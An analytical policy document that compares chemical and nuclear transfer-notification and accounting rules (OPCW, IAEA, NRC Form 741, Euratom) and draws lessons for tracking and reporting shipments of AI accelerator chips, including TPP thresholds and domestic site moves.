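Schedule 1 records match far better. For 2016, both governments involved had notified the OPCW of all 13 declared transfers, which totaled 28.45 grams, and the OPCW's later figures show only an occasional missing notice. Advance notice may not be the reason for this accuracy, because Schedule 1 transfers are also rare and small, and governments report them one at a time, so OPCW staff can compare two descriptions of the same transfer.

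The nuclear accounts are better evidence on timing. Governments file them after shipment but describe individual batches, and the IAEA eventually matched nearly all of those from the early 1980s. Adding shipments together therefore seems to make records harder to match than reporting them late does. When two governments' yearly totals for a chemical differ by 40 tonnes, OPCW staff can't tell which shipment caused the gap, and the governments have to ask their companies.

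If governments declared only yearly totals for AI chips, they would lose the benefit of serial numbers. Suppose the United States declared 50,000 accelerators exported to Malaysia and Malaysia declared 47,500 imported. Officials would know that the totals differed by 2,500, but not which chips were missing or which data centers to contact. If companies reported each consignment by serial number within a week of delivery, officials could list the missing chips immediately. A government therefore does not need advance notice to keep accurate records.

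### Repairs that left the rate unchanged

States and the OPCW have tried to reduce the chemical discrepancies for years. In 2008 the member states adopted guidelines for declaring imports and exports, citing the need to reduce discrepancies as a reason for uniform reporting. In 2010 the Secretariat began working with the World Customs Organization to give the most traded chemicals their own customs codes. Codes for 33 of them took effect in January 2017, and the Secretariat planned another 15 for 2022. In 2017 the Secretariat also added a database module to record the causes governments had already found for discrepancies.

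The discrepancy rate was 68 percent for 2014 and 70 percent for 2023. The repairs may have kept it from rising, and some may need more time to work, but they left the system of national totals in place. They also depend on governments that have limited information themselves. Some national officials told Vestergaard and colleagues that their customs service was a "black box" because they had no access to its data.

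MATCH, a prototype from the Stimson Center, takes the more promising approach of comparing records before anyone adds them up. The exporting and importing companies enter each transaction in a shared ledger. If the quantities differ, the software alerts the companies, and either can add a correction without erasing the original entry. The ledger then produces the yearly totals for both governments. Twelve national authorities and several other organisations, including the OPCW, spent 362 hours testing the second version. The tests used invented countries and companies, so they do not show how far the real discrepancy rate would fall.

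One critic told the team it was "balancing the books for the sake of balancing the books". The team fairly replied that officials cannot pick out a suspicious shipment among hundreds of innocent mismatches. But it acknowledges that MATCH does not aim to detect deliberate smuggling outside the reporting system. Chip records would have the same limit, even if they matched perfectly.

### What a month's delay costs

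Exporters' most obvious objection to advance notice is the delay. Its cost depends on the price of the chips and how fast they lose value. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a company buys 10,000 accelerators at $40,000 each and writes them down evenly over four years.

loss per idle day = 10,000 × $40,000 ÷ (4 × 365) ≈ $274,000

| Days idle | Written down over four years | Written down over three years |
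|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.7 million | $3.7 million |
| 14 | $3.8 million | $5.1 million |
| 30 | $8.2 million | $11.0 million |

With the four-year write-down, 30 idle days cost about 2 percent of the purchase price. The loss would be greater if the chips lost most of their value early. If they lost 40 percent in the first year, for example, a month's wait would cost about $13 million. Interest on the purchase would add to this, and a cloud company might prefer to count the rent it could have charged. To inform a real rule, the calculation would need current contract prices and resale values, because both change with each new generation of chips.

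Most of this loss is avoidable, because chips lose value only while they sit finished and waiting. Suppose the server builder needs six weeks to assemble and test the order. It knows who the buyer is when it signs the contract, so it can give 30 days' notice in the second week of assembly and ship as soon as the racks are ready. The notice period then doesn't delay delivery, as long as the builder can predict roughly when it will finish. A distributor selling from a warehouse would have to wait the full month, because its chips are already finished.

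Urgent repairs are the hardest case for notice before shipment. If a server with eight accelerators fails in Malaysia, the owner could not have given notice of the replacement a month earlier. By the same formula, eight idle accelerators lose only about $6,600 of value in 30 days, but the real loss could be much larger if the failure held up a computing job that used thousands of other chips. The owner could keep spares on site, but they would lose value while unused.

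CWC member states dealt with a similar problem by letting small medical shipments of saxitoxin leave without the 30-day wait. A chip rule could likewise accept notice of a repair on the day the replacement leaves. To stop companies from disguising ordinary sales as repairs, the notice should list the serial numbers of the failed accelerators, and the owner should have to return them or show inspectors that it has scrapped them.

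### Plans that change

Some advance notices will be wrong, because a buyer may cancel, a factory may finish late, or an airline may have no room for the crate. If the inspectorate treated every notice as a completed transfer, its records would include chips that never left. Governments that compile chemical declarations from permits already have this problem.

A date window would allow for small delays. The exporter could give notice that it will crate the rack between 29 March and 2 April, then confirm the day 48 hours beforehand so that an inspector can attend. If the exporter did not report a departure within, say, 30 days of the window, the notice would lapse and the inspectorate would ask what had happened to the rack.

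Larger changes need an amendment, and the rules should state which ones restart the notice period. A new recipient should restart it. Otherwise, an exporter could name a respectable data center on 1 March and substitute a front company on 30 March, leaving no time to check it. A larger quantity should also restart the period, at least for the added chips, but a new flight should not. As in MATCH, an amendment should add to the earlier notice rather than replace it, so that an investigator can later see a pattern of last-minute substitutions.

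### Commercial secrets and theft

A notice before shipment that 10,000 accelerators were going to one building could let the buyer's competitors infer how much computing the buyer was about to add, and investors could trade on that information. A report after delivery also reveals the purchase, but by then the buyer has the chips and may have announced the project. Yearly national totals reveal much less, which is probably one reason governments accepted them for industrial chemicals. Some governments worried that MATCH would lead to "verification creep", meaning that officials would begin to see individual transactions that the Convention does not require companies to disclose.

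The OPCW's experience suggests that an international body can handle confidential material, though somewhat more slowly. States classified half of the documents they sent to the Secretariat in 2017, and those documents contained 73 percent of the pages. Since that year, the Secretariat has given each discrepancy a reference key so that officials can email about it without revealing which countries are involved. The OPCW tells officials never to name the other state in an ordinary email, and it added more advice on confidentiality to its *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022).

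Chip notices could use similar restrictions. In the MATCH design, an exporter sees only its outgoing shipments and an importer only its incoming ones. An inspectorate could also limit what its own staff see. Analysts matching records would see serial numbers and a code for each company, and only the team handling a shipment would see the names. The inspectorate should keep a log of who opened each notice. Restricting access lowers the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it, so a company with a very sensitive order might reasonably still be unhappy.

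Advance notice also creates a risk of theft. At the assumed price, a rack of 72 accelerators is worth about $2.9 million, and thieves who obtained a list of crating dates would know when to wait outside the factory. Inspectors need the date and place of crating, but not the truck's route, the driver's name or where the crate will spend the night, so the form should omit those details. Most staff could see only the week of the shipment, and the inspectors attending could receive the exact time a day or two ahead. A report filed after delivery avoids the added risk of theft in transit, but the list of data centers and their stocks would still need protection.

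### Three designs against three kinds of operator

China's 1991 letter on nuclear exports combined advance notice with later confirmation of what had been shipped. A chip rule could do the same and also require the recipient to confirm arrival. The table compares how this design and simpler ones would work with an honest operator, a careless one, and one that intends to divert chips.

| Design | Honest operator | Careless operator | Deliberate diverter |
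|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice only | Inspectors can check the rack, but nobody records its arrival | Cancelled shipments stay in the records | Can give a truthful notice, then redirect the rack |
| After-the-fact report only | No waiting, and the records are correct within weeks | A late report leaves a gap | Has weeks to move the chips before anyone expects a report |
| Advance notice and confirmation of arrival | One extra form, and waiting only if the chips are ready early | A reminder goes out when confirmation is overdue | Must obtain a false confirmation or explain a missing one |

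For honest operators, the difference is mostly cost. Reporting after shipment is the cheapest option and, with serial numbers, produces good records. Advance notice alone is a poor choice because it requires operators to forecast shipments but doesn't record what happened. The United States would know that a rack was due to leave on 31 March, but two years later the inspectorate could still list it as bound for Malaysia.

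The combined design helps with careless operators because somebody is expecting the rack. If the notice gives an arrival date of 5 April and the data center hasn't confirmed receipt by 12 April, software can send a reminder while the staff still remember the delivery. Under an after-the-fact rule, the inspectorate doesn't know that a report is missing until the other party files one. If both parties forget, the move stays out of the records until someone counts the chips.

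The combined design also makes diversion harder when at least one party is honest. Suppose the American builder gives a proper notice and a freight company then sends the crate to a different buyer. The Malaysian data center will not confirm a rack it never received, and the inspectorate can start asking questions within days. To avoid this, the diverter would need an accomplice at the data center to falsely report receiving the 72 serial numbers. If Malaysia had agreed to inspection visits, an inspector could expose that lie by asking to see the machines.

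A diverter who controls both the sender and the recipient can file no notice, and none of the three designs would then produce a warning. A longer notice period would not help, because it would delay only the companies that comply. To find such a transfer, inspectors need a record that the diverter did not write. If the chip manufacturer reports the serial numbers of everything it sells, inspectors can ask the server builder to show them the 72 accelerators it bought. If the builder cannot produce them and has filed no notice of a transfer, it has broken the rule, and inspectors can look for those serial numbers elsewhere.

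## Setting the quantity that triggers notice

A notice rule needs a minimum quantity, or a decision to have none. If the minimum is too low, exporters and officials will spend much of their time on samples and spare parts. If it is too high, someone can build up a large stock from shipments that are each too small to report.

### Limits for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires notice for transfers of any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical, including small medical shipments of saxitoxin. For the other two schedules, it sets yearly thresholds above which factories must file declarations. Under guidelines that member states adopted in 2008, governments use the same thresholds for imports and exports.

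| Chemicals | Yearly limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | None | Sarin |
| Schedule 2: BZ | 1 kilogram | BZ itself, a drug that causes delirium |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kilograms | Amiton, a nerve agent first sold as a pesticide |
| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard agent |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | Triethanolamine, the shampoo ingredient |

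Because the limits apply to a year's trade, a company can't avoid reporting by splitting an order into smaller deliveries. Forty one-tonne deliveries of triethanolamine count the same as one delivery of 40 tonnes. Splitting the order among several companies can still avoid a report if a government applies the limit to each company separately. Three importers could then bring in 25 tonnes each, 75 tonnes in all, without any of them having to report.

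### The effective kilogram

The nuclear rules use a single limit for all materials, one effective kilogram, and adjust for danger in the unit itself. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, gives this formula:

| Material | Multiply its weight in kilograms by | Amount that makes one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 | 1 kilogram |
| Uranium enriched to 1 percent or more | The square of the enrichment | 25 kilograms at 20 percent, 625 kilograms at 4 percent |
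| Uranium between 0.5 and 1 percent, including natural uranium | 0.0001 | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5 percent or less, and thorium | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |

The formula takes enrichment as a fraction, so 4 percent is 0.04. For a tonne of reactor fuel:

1,000 kg × 0.04² = 1,000 × 0.0016 = 1.6 effective kilograms

Because the formula squares the enrichment, doubling the enrichment makes each kilogram of uranium count four times as much. One effective kilogram therefore contains less uranium-235 at higher enrichment, with 25 kilograms at 4 percent and 5 kilograms at 20 percent. The limit is stricter for the 20 percent material because a bomb-maker would have much less enriching left to do.

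### Iran's unreported import of 1991

In 1991 Iran imported three uranium compounds from China and did not tell the IAEA. They were 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which is the form that centrifuges enrich, 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 kilograms of uranium dioxide. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) gives the total as about 1.8 tonnes, or 0.13 effective kilograms. The second figure is not 0.18 because only the uranium in the compounds counts:

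(1,000 × 0.676) + (400 × 0.758) + (400 × 0.881) ≈ 1,332 kg of uranium

1,332 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.13 effective kilograms

The shipment was too small to require advance notice from either government. Iran's safeguards agreement required notice only of imports above one effective kilogram, and the promise China made in November of that year to report its exports had the same minimum. The IAEA therefore had no Chinese report that would have exposed the gap in Iran's accounts.

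The import came to light more than eleven years later. In August 2002 the media reported that Iran was building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak, and the head of the IAEA arranged to visit them. The IAEA had also repeatedly asked the supplier, which it did not name in its report, about certain transfers to Iran. The supplier eventually confirmed them, and the IAEA raised the matter with Iran during the visit in February 2003. Iran acknowledged importing the material, which it was storing at an undeclared laboratory in Tehran.

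In a letter of 26 February 2003, Iran argued that Articles 34(c) and 95 of its safeguards agreement did not require it to report the import at all, because the total did not exceed one effective kilogram. The IAEA answered that the two articles impose separate duties. Under Article 34(c), a state must report in its accounts any uranium pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment, whatever the amount. Article 95 also requires advance notice, but only if an import exceeds one effective kilogram.

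The IAEA's argument was much stronger. On Iran's reading, a state could import 9.9 tonnes of natural uranium without ever recording it in its accounts, so the IAEA could not keep a reliable balance. Iran's argument also did not explain why Iran had failed to report what it did with the uranium. It had turned most of the tetrafluoride into metal in 2000 and had irradiated small amounts of the dioxide in a research reactor. Iran submitted the missing import report in April 2003, about twelve years late.

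Iran continued to play down the amount. In a statement to the IAEA's Board, Iran (2003) compared its 0.13 effective kilograms with what it called the agency's inspection thresholds, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The comparison mixes units, because the thresholds are in ordinary kilograms. A fairer comparison is with the 10 tonnes of natural uranium that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. Iran had imported about 13 percent of that.

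The import was too small to make a bomb, but the IAEA noted it was "not insignificant" for research. Iran used some of the dioxide to test processes for a planned conversion plant. Inspectors also found that one of the hexafluoride cylinders was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran blamed leaking valves for the loss of 1.9 kilograms, and inspectors were still investigating the cylinders in September 2003. Iran later admitted it had tested centrifuges with some of the imported hexafluoride.

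A chip rule should therefore have one threshold for advance notice and a much lower one, or none, for the records. Stating both in the same clause would make it harder for a government to claim, as Iran did, that a shipment exempt from notice is also exempt from every other requirement.

### Adding shipments together

An exporter could avoid a limit on single shipments by dividing the goods. For example, 20 tonnes of natural uranium is 2 effective kilograms, but three shipments of 6.7 tonnes are only 0.67 effective kilograms each. INFCIRC/153 counters this by adding together successive shipments to the same state within three months, so the exporting government would have to give notice of all three. The same rule applies to imports.

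An exporter can still avoid giving notice by spreading out its shipments. If it sent 9.9 tonnes of natural uranium slightly less often than every three months, it could export nearly 40 tonnes in little more than a year. It could also send 9.9 tonnes to each of several countries at once. The IAEA would still see these shipments in the states' monthly accounts, because they have no one-kilogram minimum. It would lose only the chance to inspect the material before it left.

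The American rule has two further gaps. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 75.43 Circumstances requiring advance notification*, the total includes only shipments that a company "anticipates" making, so the first shipment may already have left without notice when an unexpected second order arrives. As worded, the rule also counts each licensee's shipments separately. Two companies could each send Japan 600 kilograms of 4 percent enriched uranium (0.96 effective kilograms) in the same week, and neither would have to give notice, even though the shipments total 1.92 effective kilograms.

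Chip sellers would run into the second problem often, because a data center can buy from several distributors. Suppose a rule requires notice once a buyer has received 1,000 accelerators in three months, and a buyer orders 400 from each of three distributors. None of the distributors knows about the other two, so each will believe that the buyer is below the limit. Only an authority that receives a record of every sale can add them up, so a limit on a buyer's total works only if sellers also report sales below it.

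### Converting computing limits into chips

Total processing performance (TPP) is the closest thing to an effective kilogram for chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. Many chips work twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length stops that from doubling the score. The formula excludes any extra speed from skipping zeros in the data.

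Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, performs about 494.5 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

To convert a limit into a number of chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence, not a notice, above 12,000,000 TPP, but the arithmetic is the same:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule had an allowance for small shipments. According to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a company could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP (almost exactly 1,700 H100s) in a calendar year without the exporter needing a licence. The draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster is 253,184 TPP, or 16 H100s.

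Far fewer of the newer chips fit within these limits. Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 accelerators, each with a TPP of about 40,000. The GB200's successor, Rubin, has a TPP of at least 140,000, based on Nvidia's published training speed of 35,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers.

| Limit | H100s | GB200 accelerators | Rubin accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule, 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | 300 | 85 |
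| Diffusion Rule allowance, 26,900,000 TPP a year | 1,699 | 672 | 192 |
| Draft treaty's cluster limit, 253,184 TPP | 16 | 6 | 1 |

Each figure is the largest whole number of chips that stays within the limit. If the rack bound for Malaysia holds 72 GB200 accelerators, its total is 2,880,000 TPP, about a quarter of the American limit but more than eleven times the draft treaty's.

The draft treaty also limits a cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Older chips can exceed this limit while staying within the computing limit. Nvidia's A100 from 2020 scores only 4,992 TPP, so the computing limit would allow 50 of them. But each can have 80 gigabytes of memory, the same as an H100, so 17 of them would exceed the memory limit.

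### How a buyer could stay below each limit

A rule can apply its limit to each chip, each shipment, each recipient over a year, or each site. Suppose a smuggler wants 3,000 H100s, totaling about 47 million TPP, and nobody has to report amounts below the limit. The per-shipment limit here is hypothetical, and the others use figures from American rules.

| Limit applies to | Example | How the smuggler avoids notice | What would close the gap |
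|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip | 21,000 TPP | Orders all 3,000 at once, because each H100 is below the limit | A second limit on the total |
| Each shipment | 1,000,000 TPP | Sends 48 crates of up to 63 chips | Adding shipments together over time |
| Each recipient, per calendar year | 26,900,000 TPP | Orders 1,500 in December and 1,500 in January, or uses two front companies | A rolling year, and counting companies with the same owner together |
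| Each site | 12,000,000 TPP | Puts 750 chips in each of four unconnected data centers | Counting sites with the same owner together |

A limit on each chip is the easiest to apply, because the manufacturer can calculate total processing performance (TPP) once for every unit it sells. For example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security limited its January 2026 change in licensing policy for China to chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. But a per-chip limit doesn't account for how many chips a buyer accumulates. A buyer can get the computing power of 1,000 GB200 accelerators from about 2,530 H100s, although connecting and powering more chips costs more.

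Chip designers can also aim just below the limit. In 2023, BIS introduced a notice requirement for less powerful chips, which started at 2,400 TPP for many data-center chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of 2,368. Matching the TPP of one H100 would take about seven H20s, none of which would require notice under that rule.

Limits on shipments suit advance notice because an inspector visits a particular consignment. The smuggler's 48 crates would get past a limit that applied to each shipment separately, but a rule that added up shipments over three months, like the IAEA's, would catch them unless the smuggler spread them over years. At 63 chips every three months, 3,000 chips would take almost twelve years to deliver and would be obsolete by then. Adding up shipments is therefore more effective for chips than for uranium, which does not lose its value while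 a buyer waits.

A yearly limit for each recipient catches purchases spread over many shipments, but it depends on knowing who the recipient is. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited credible reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. Under the Diffusion Rule's allowance, ten subsidiaries that each looked like a separate customer could have received almost 17,000 H100s a year. The allowance did not limit the number of shipments, so each subsidiary could have taken its share in one delivery or many.

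Limits on sites come closest to measuring what worries governments, a large amount of computing power working together. The November 2026 rule counts linked data centers as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator might do this to comply with the rule, but a smuggler could do the same to stay below the limit at every site.

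The draft treaty has more provisions to prevent this. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on the same job. It also forbids governments from breaking up clusters to escape the limit. The reason is that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, would need about two years to reach the amount of training the treaty prohibits, but ten such groups cooperating efficiently could reach it in about 73 days.

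The draft's 14-day notice rule covers any planned transfer of AI chips. The cluster limit determines which chips governments must keep in monitored facilities and does not affect this rule. Read literally, the rule would apply to the sale of a single accelerator to a university. The commentary suggests a looser standard, under which governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100's worth of computing. The treaty would need to specify which it means, because the two readings treat most small buyers differently.

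The nuclear rules cover some sites because of the quantity they hold and others because of their type. An older edition of the American rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguards on Nuclear Material* (2007), defined an installation as any place licensed to hold more than one effective kilogram, but it also included reactors, fuel factories and several other kinds of plant, whatever amount they held. A chip rule could similarly list server builders and large distributors by name, so they could not avoid it by keeping their stock low on the day of a count.

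### How the limits age

One effective kilogram of natural uranium is 10 tonnes, as it was in 1972. The effect of a chip limit changes as chips improve, and how it changes depends on the unit. A limit on the number of chips becomes looser with each generation. If a rule required notice for shipments of more than 100 accelerators, an exporter could have sent 1.6 million TPP without notice when the H100 was new. With Rubin accelerators, it could send 14 million, almost nine times as much.

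A limit in TPP has the opposite problem. As chips become more powerful, the same limit allows fewer of them, so it gradually applies to smaller buyers. A limit of 12,000,000 TPP would allow ten racks of 72 H100s, four racks of GB200 accelerators, or one rack of Rubins. A limit that once applied only to large data centers would then apply to a company with two racks of Rubins.

The same happens with limits on each chip. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, scores about 5,300 TPP, above the 4,800 threshold that American rules use for data-center chips. BIS responded in 2023 by exempting some chips for consumer use. This protects gamers, but officials then have to judge what a chip is for, and buyers can still put gaming cards in a data center.

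Raising a TPP limit every year to keep the number of notices steady might not be safe. The draft treaty's commentary predicts that developers will get more capable AI from the same amount of computing, and suggests that the cluster limit might have to fall from 16 H100s to 8. Eight H100s have 126,592 TPP, less than one Rubin accelerator. At that level, anyone who owned a single Rubin would have to keep it in a monitored facility, so the limit would no longer spare hobbyists, which was one reason the drafters chose 16 H100s.

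Whoever revises the limit will therefore often have to choose between more notices and more unreported computing power. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the cluster limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. This would be much faster than the procedure for the IAEA's equipment list, which has not changed since the 1990s. Under a notice rule, a lower limit should apply only to shipments that leave after the new notice period has ended.

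## Moves between sites in one country

International notice rules mostly apply when goods cross a border. Under these rules alone, a company could report the arrival of a rack of AI chips at a data center in Malaysia, then truck it to another Malaysian building a week later without telling anyone. The records would still show the right country, but an inspector would go to the wrong address. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by keeping accounts for each site.

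### Material balance areas

Nuclear accounting records material moving from one material balance area to another, so each site, or part of a site, has its own balance. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets the rules for civil nuclear operators in the European Union. (Euratom is the EU's nuclear community.) For larger installations, the Commission sets the boundaries of these areas after consulting the operator and the member state.

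Area boundaries determine which moves an operator has to report. A move between two areas changes both areas' accounts, but a move inside one area appears only in the operator's own records. If a regulator treated a company's three data centers as one area, the company could shift thousands of accelerators between them without a report. If every server hall were an area, the company would have to report moving a rack across a corridor. One area for each data center seems a sensible compromise, because an inspector needs to know which building to visit and can find the right hall on arrival.

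### The American transaction report

American companies report nuclear shipments on Form 741, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Department of Energy share. According to the NRC's *Instructions for Completing Nuclear Material Transaction Reports*, the shipper must file by the end of the next working day after the material leaves. The receiver must file within 10 days of its arrival. Companies must report any shipment containing at least one gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 4 percent reaches that threshold at 25 grams, but exporting it requires advance notice only above 625 kilograms.

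The shipper numbers its forms consecutively for each receiver, so a missing form leaves a gap in the series. The receiver must enter a code for the source of its figures. Code B means it accepted the shipper's weights, and code E means it made its own measurements. Code N means the material has arrived but the receiver needs more time to measure it, up to 60 days for low-enriched uranium and 45 days for highly enriched uranium.

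An analyst who sees code B knows that a match between the two reports is not independent evidence. A form for AI chips could similarly have the data center state whether it read the serial numbers from the running machines or from labels, or copied them from the packing list.

Suppose a factory ships a drum that it says holds 500.0 kilograms of uranium powder, and the receiver makes its own measurement and gets 499.2. The shipper/receiver difference is 0.8 kilograms. If the typical measurement error (one standard deviation) is 0.4 kilograms for the shipper and 0.3 for the receiver, and the errors are independent, then:

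combined error = √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 kg

If the regulator investigates differences of more than twice the combined error, the limit is 1.0 kilogram and this drum passes. But a thief who took 0.8 kilograms from each of ten drums would have 8 kilograms. Random errors partly cancel out over many drums, so the combined error for all ten is √10 × 0.5, or about 1.6 kilograms, and the limit is 3.2 kilograms. Officials should therefore test the running total as well as each drum. A badly calibrated scale would produce the same steady gap, so they should check the scales before accusing anyone.

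Companies typically compare the nuclear material shipped with the material received by checking items, seals and gross weights and, where appropriate, measuring the material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires them to resolve statistically significant differences and correct the causes. A 2008 NRC rule also requires companies to reconcile any discrepancies the NRC finds in the national database.

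### Monthly reports in the European Union

Regulation 2025/974 replaced Regulation 302/2005 on 6 July 2025. According to the European Commission (2025), a 2022 evaluation found that the old regulation was gradually becoming less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear industry had changed. Operators will still use the old accounting forms until 16 October 2028, and a Council of the EU document provides for the 2005 guidelines to remain in use until the Commission adopts new ones.

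Operators normally send an inventory change report for each material balance area within 15 days of the end of the month, and must send one even if nothing has moved. A missing report therefore means the operator is late, whereas a missing Form 741 could mean there was no shipment. Operators must also take a physical inventory every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between inventories, and report the result within 30 days.

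The regulation also covers companies that handle the material or arrange its sale. A carrier may accept or hand over nuclear material only with a signed and dated receipt, and brokers must keep records of their deals for at least five years after the contract expires. Similar duties would be useful for chips, because a rack could disappear while a freight company or reseller has it.

Operators that hold small quantities can ask to report yearly instead of monthly. If their stock changes, they must still report the change within 15 days of the end of the month in which it happened. This arrangement would suit a university that owns a few accelerators and rarely moves them.

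### When a domestic move needs advance notice

The reports described so far come after the material has moved. American companies covered by the country's safeguards agreements must also give advance notice of some domestic shipments. Under 10 CFR 75.43(d), they must notify the NRC before sending nuclear material to any American destination that is not on the Eligible Facilities List, which lists the places the United States has made eligible for IAEA inspection. Samples are exempt if each contains less than 0.01 effective kilogram, which is 10 grams of plutonium or 6.25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 percent.

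The notice is due at least 20 days before anyone prepares the material for shipment, according to the eCFR's *Timing of advance notification* (1980). The NRC can accept a shorter period for good cause if waiting would delay the shipment. The company must phone the NRC as soon as possible if its planned shipment is delayed.

A shipment between two listed facilities needs no advance notice, presumably because the IAEA can inspect the material at either end. Inspectors may want to see material before it is shipped to an unlisted place, where they can't inspect it.

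The EU rules are similar. Under the European Commission's regulation, a shipment of reactor fuel from Germany to Spain normally needs no advance notice, although it crosses a border. A shipment from Germany to France needs notice if it exceeds one effective kilogram, probably because France has nuclear weapons and a different safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The Commission must receive the notice at least eight working days before the material is packed. Shipments from one installation to the same country are added together over 12 months, compared with three months under INFCIRC/153.

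The details of the American rules may change. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists two proposals, planned for March and June 2026, that would amend the part of the regulations that contains them. The domestic notice rule was still in force in July 2026.

### Three models applied to one firm

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on annual declarations for domestic moves. Part VI of the Verification Annex (published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) requires a state to declare what each of its main Schedule 1 production facilities did during the year. The declaration is due within 90 days after the year ends and lists shipments to other facilities in the country, with the quantity, recipient and purpose of each. For a state's single small-scale facility, its main production site for these chemicals, the declaration must also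 list what the facility receives. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt.

Suppose a company has three declared data centers in Malaysia, in Johor, Cyberjaya and Melaka. In 2027 it sends three consignments:

- On 2 March, eight racks of 72 accelerators (576 chips) go from Johor to Cyberjaya.
- In June, Johor sends 20 faulty chips to a repair workshop in Penang.
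- In September, Melaka sells one rack (72 chips) to a buyer whose site is not declared.

The workshop is not declared either, and neither it nor the buyer has to file reports. The table applies each model to these 668 chips but does not cover the return of the repaired ones.

| Model | What the company files | When | What the inspectorate would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual declaration, as in the CWC | Three site declarations with four entries | By 30 March 2028 | Where the chips were during 2027 |
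| Report for each move, as on Form 741 | Four reports | One working day after departure and 10 days after arrival | The chance to check the chips before they leave |
| Advance notice for unlisted destinations, as in 10 CFR 75.43(d) | Two notices | 20 days before packing | The move of 576 chips to Cyberjaya |

The annual declaration has four entries because Johor lists the eight racks as sent and Cyberjaya lists them as received. This is the least burdensome model, but an inspector who visited Johor in April 2027 would find 576 chips missing and no record explaining why, and the official explanation might arrive eleven months later. By the time the inspectorate learned of the September sale, the buyer would have had the rack for about half a year.

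If every move required a report, the Johor and Cyberjaya sites would each report the eight racks within days. The company would fill in both halves of the forms for the repair and the sale, as American companies do when the other party has no duty to file. The NRC estimates an hour and a quarter per form, so the four reports would take five hours. But because the seller would also write the receiver's half of the sale report, it would not show that the rack had reached the buyer. If the buyer resold the rack, nobody would have to report the resale.

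Under the advance notice rule, the inspectorate would learn of the sale and the repair in time to visit. The rule would not cover 86 percent of the chips moved, because Cyberjaya is a declared site. It also would not cover the return of the repaired chips, so the workshop could keep five of the 20 without leaving a gap in the notices.

Copying the exception for samples could remove the notice for repairs altogether. A hundredth of the 12,000,000 TPP limit in the American rule of November 2026 is 120,000 TPP, or three GB200 accelerators. If each faulty chip counted as a separate sample, the exception would cover all 20, or even 2,000. The American wording limits the exception to "small quantities" but sets no total. A chip rule should set one, such as 20 chips per site each month.

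Reporting every move works well alongside advance notice of moves to undeclared sites. The company would send six messages for the three consignments, and the inspectorate would know where the racks were and which ones were about to go to an undeclared site. American nuclear companies already do both, because they must still file Form 741 when they give advance notice. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require advance notice of all three consignments. For the Johor racks, this would let inspectors watch the packing, but even without notice they could read the serial numbers in Cyberjaya a week later.

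Such reports would also make it harder to show inspectors the same chips twice. A company that had lost 576 accelerators from Cyberjaya might truck in replacements from Johor the night before a visit. If inspectors recorded only totals and had counted Johor earlier that week, both sites would appear complete. If they also recorded serial numbers, they would see that they had already counted the replacements in Johor, and the company would have to explain why it had not reported moving them.

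### Counting chips and counting powder

A list of numbered items can be more exact than a nuclear processing plant's records. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005) call for the inventory list at a reactor or store to match "the actual physical reality". In the processing areas of a plant that handles powder or liquid, the list is based on what went into the process or on preliminary measurements, and the operator refines the figures for the next stocktaking.

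Suppose Johor started 2027 with 5,000 chips and sent out 596, leaving 4,404 on its books. If inspectors count 4,400, they can list the serial numbers of the missing four. In the powder example, a gap of the same proportion, about 0.09 percent, would be well within measurement error.

This advantage disappears if somebody takes a numbered item apart and records only the whole. The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut lost track of two fuel rods this way. Travers (2001), in *Spent Fuel Missing from Millstone Unit 1*, told the NRC's commissioners that workers had taken apart a damaged fuel assembly for testing in 1972. One rod bent and could not be put back, and a new tie rod took the place of another. According to the NRC, the plant's map of its storage pool first left out the two rods in 1980. The company first told the NRC in November 2000 that it could not find them.

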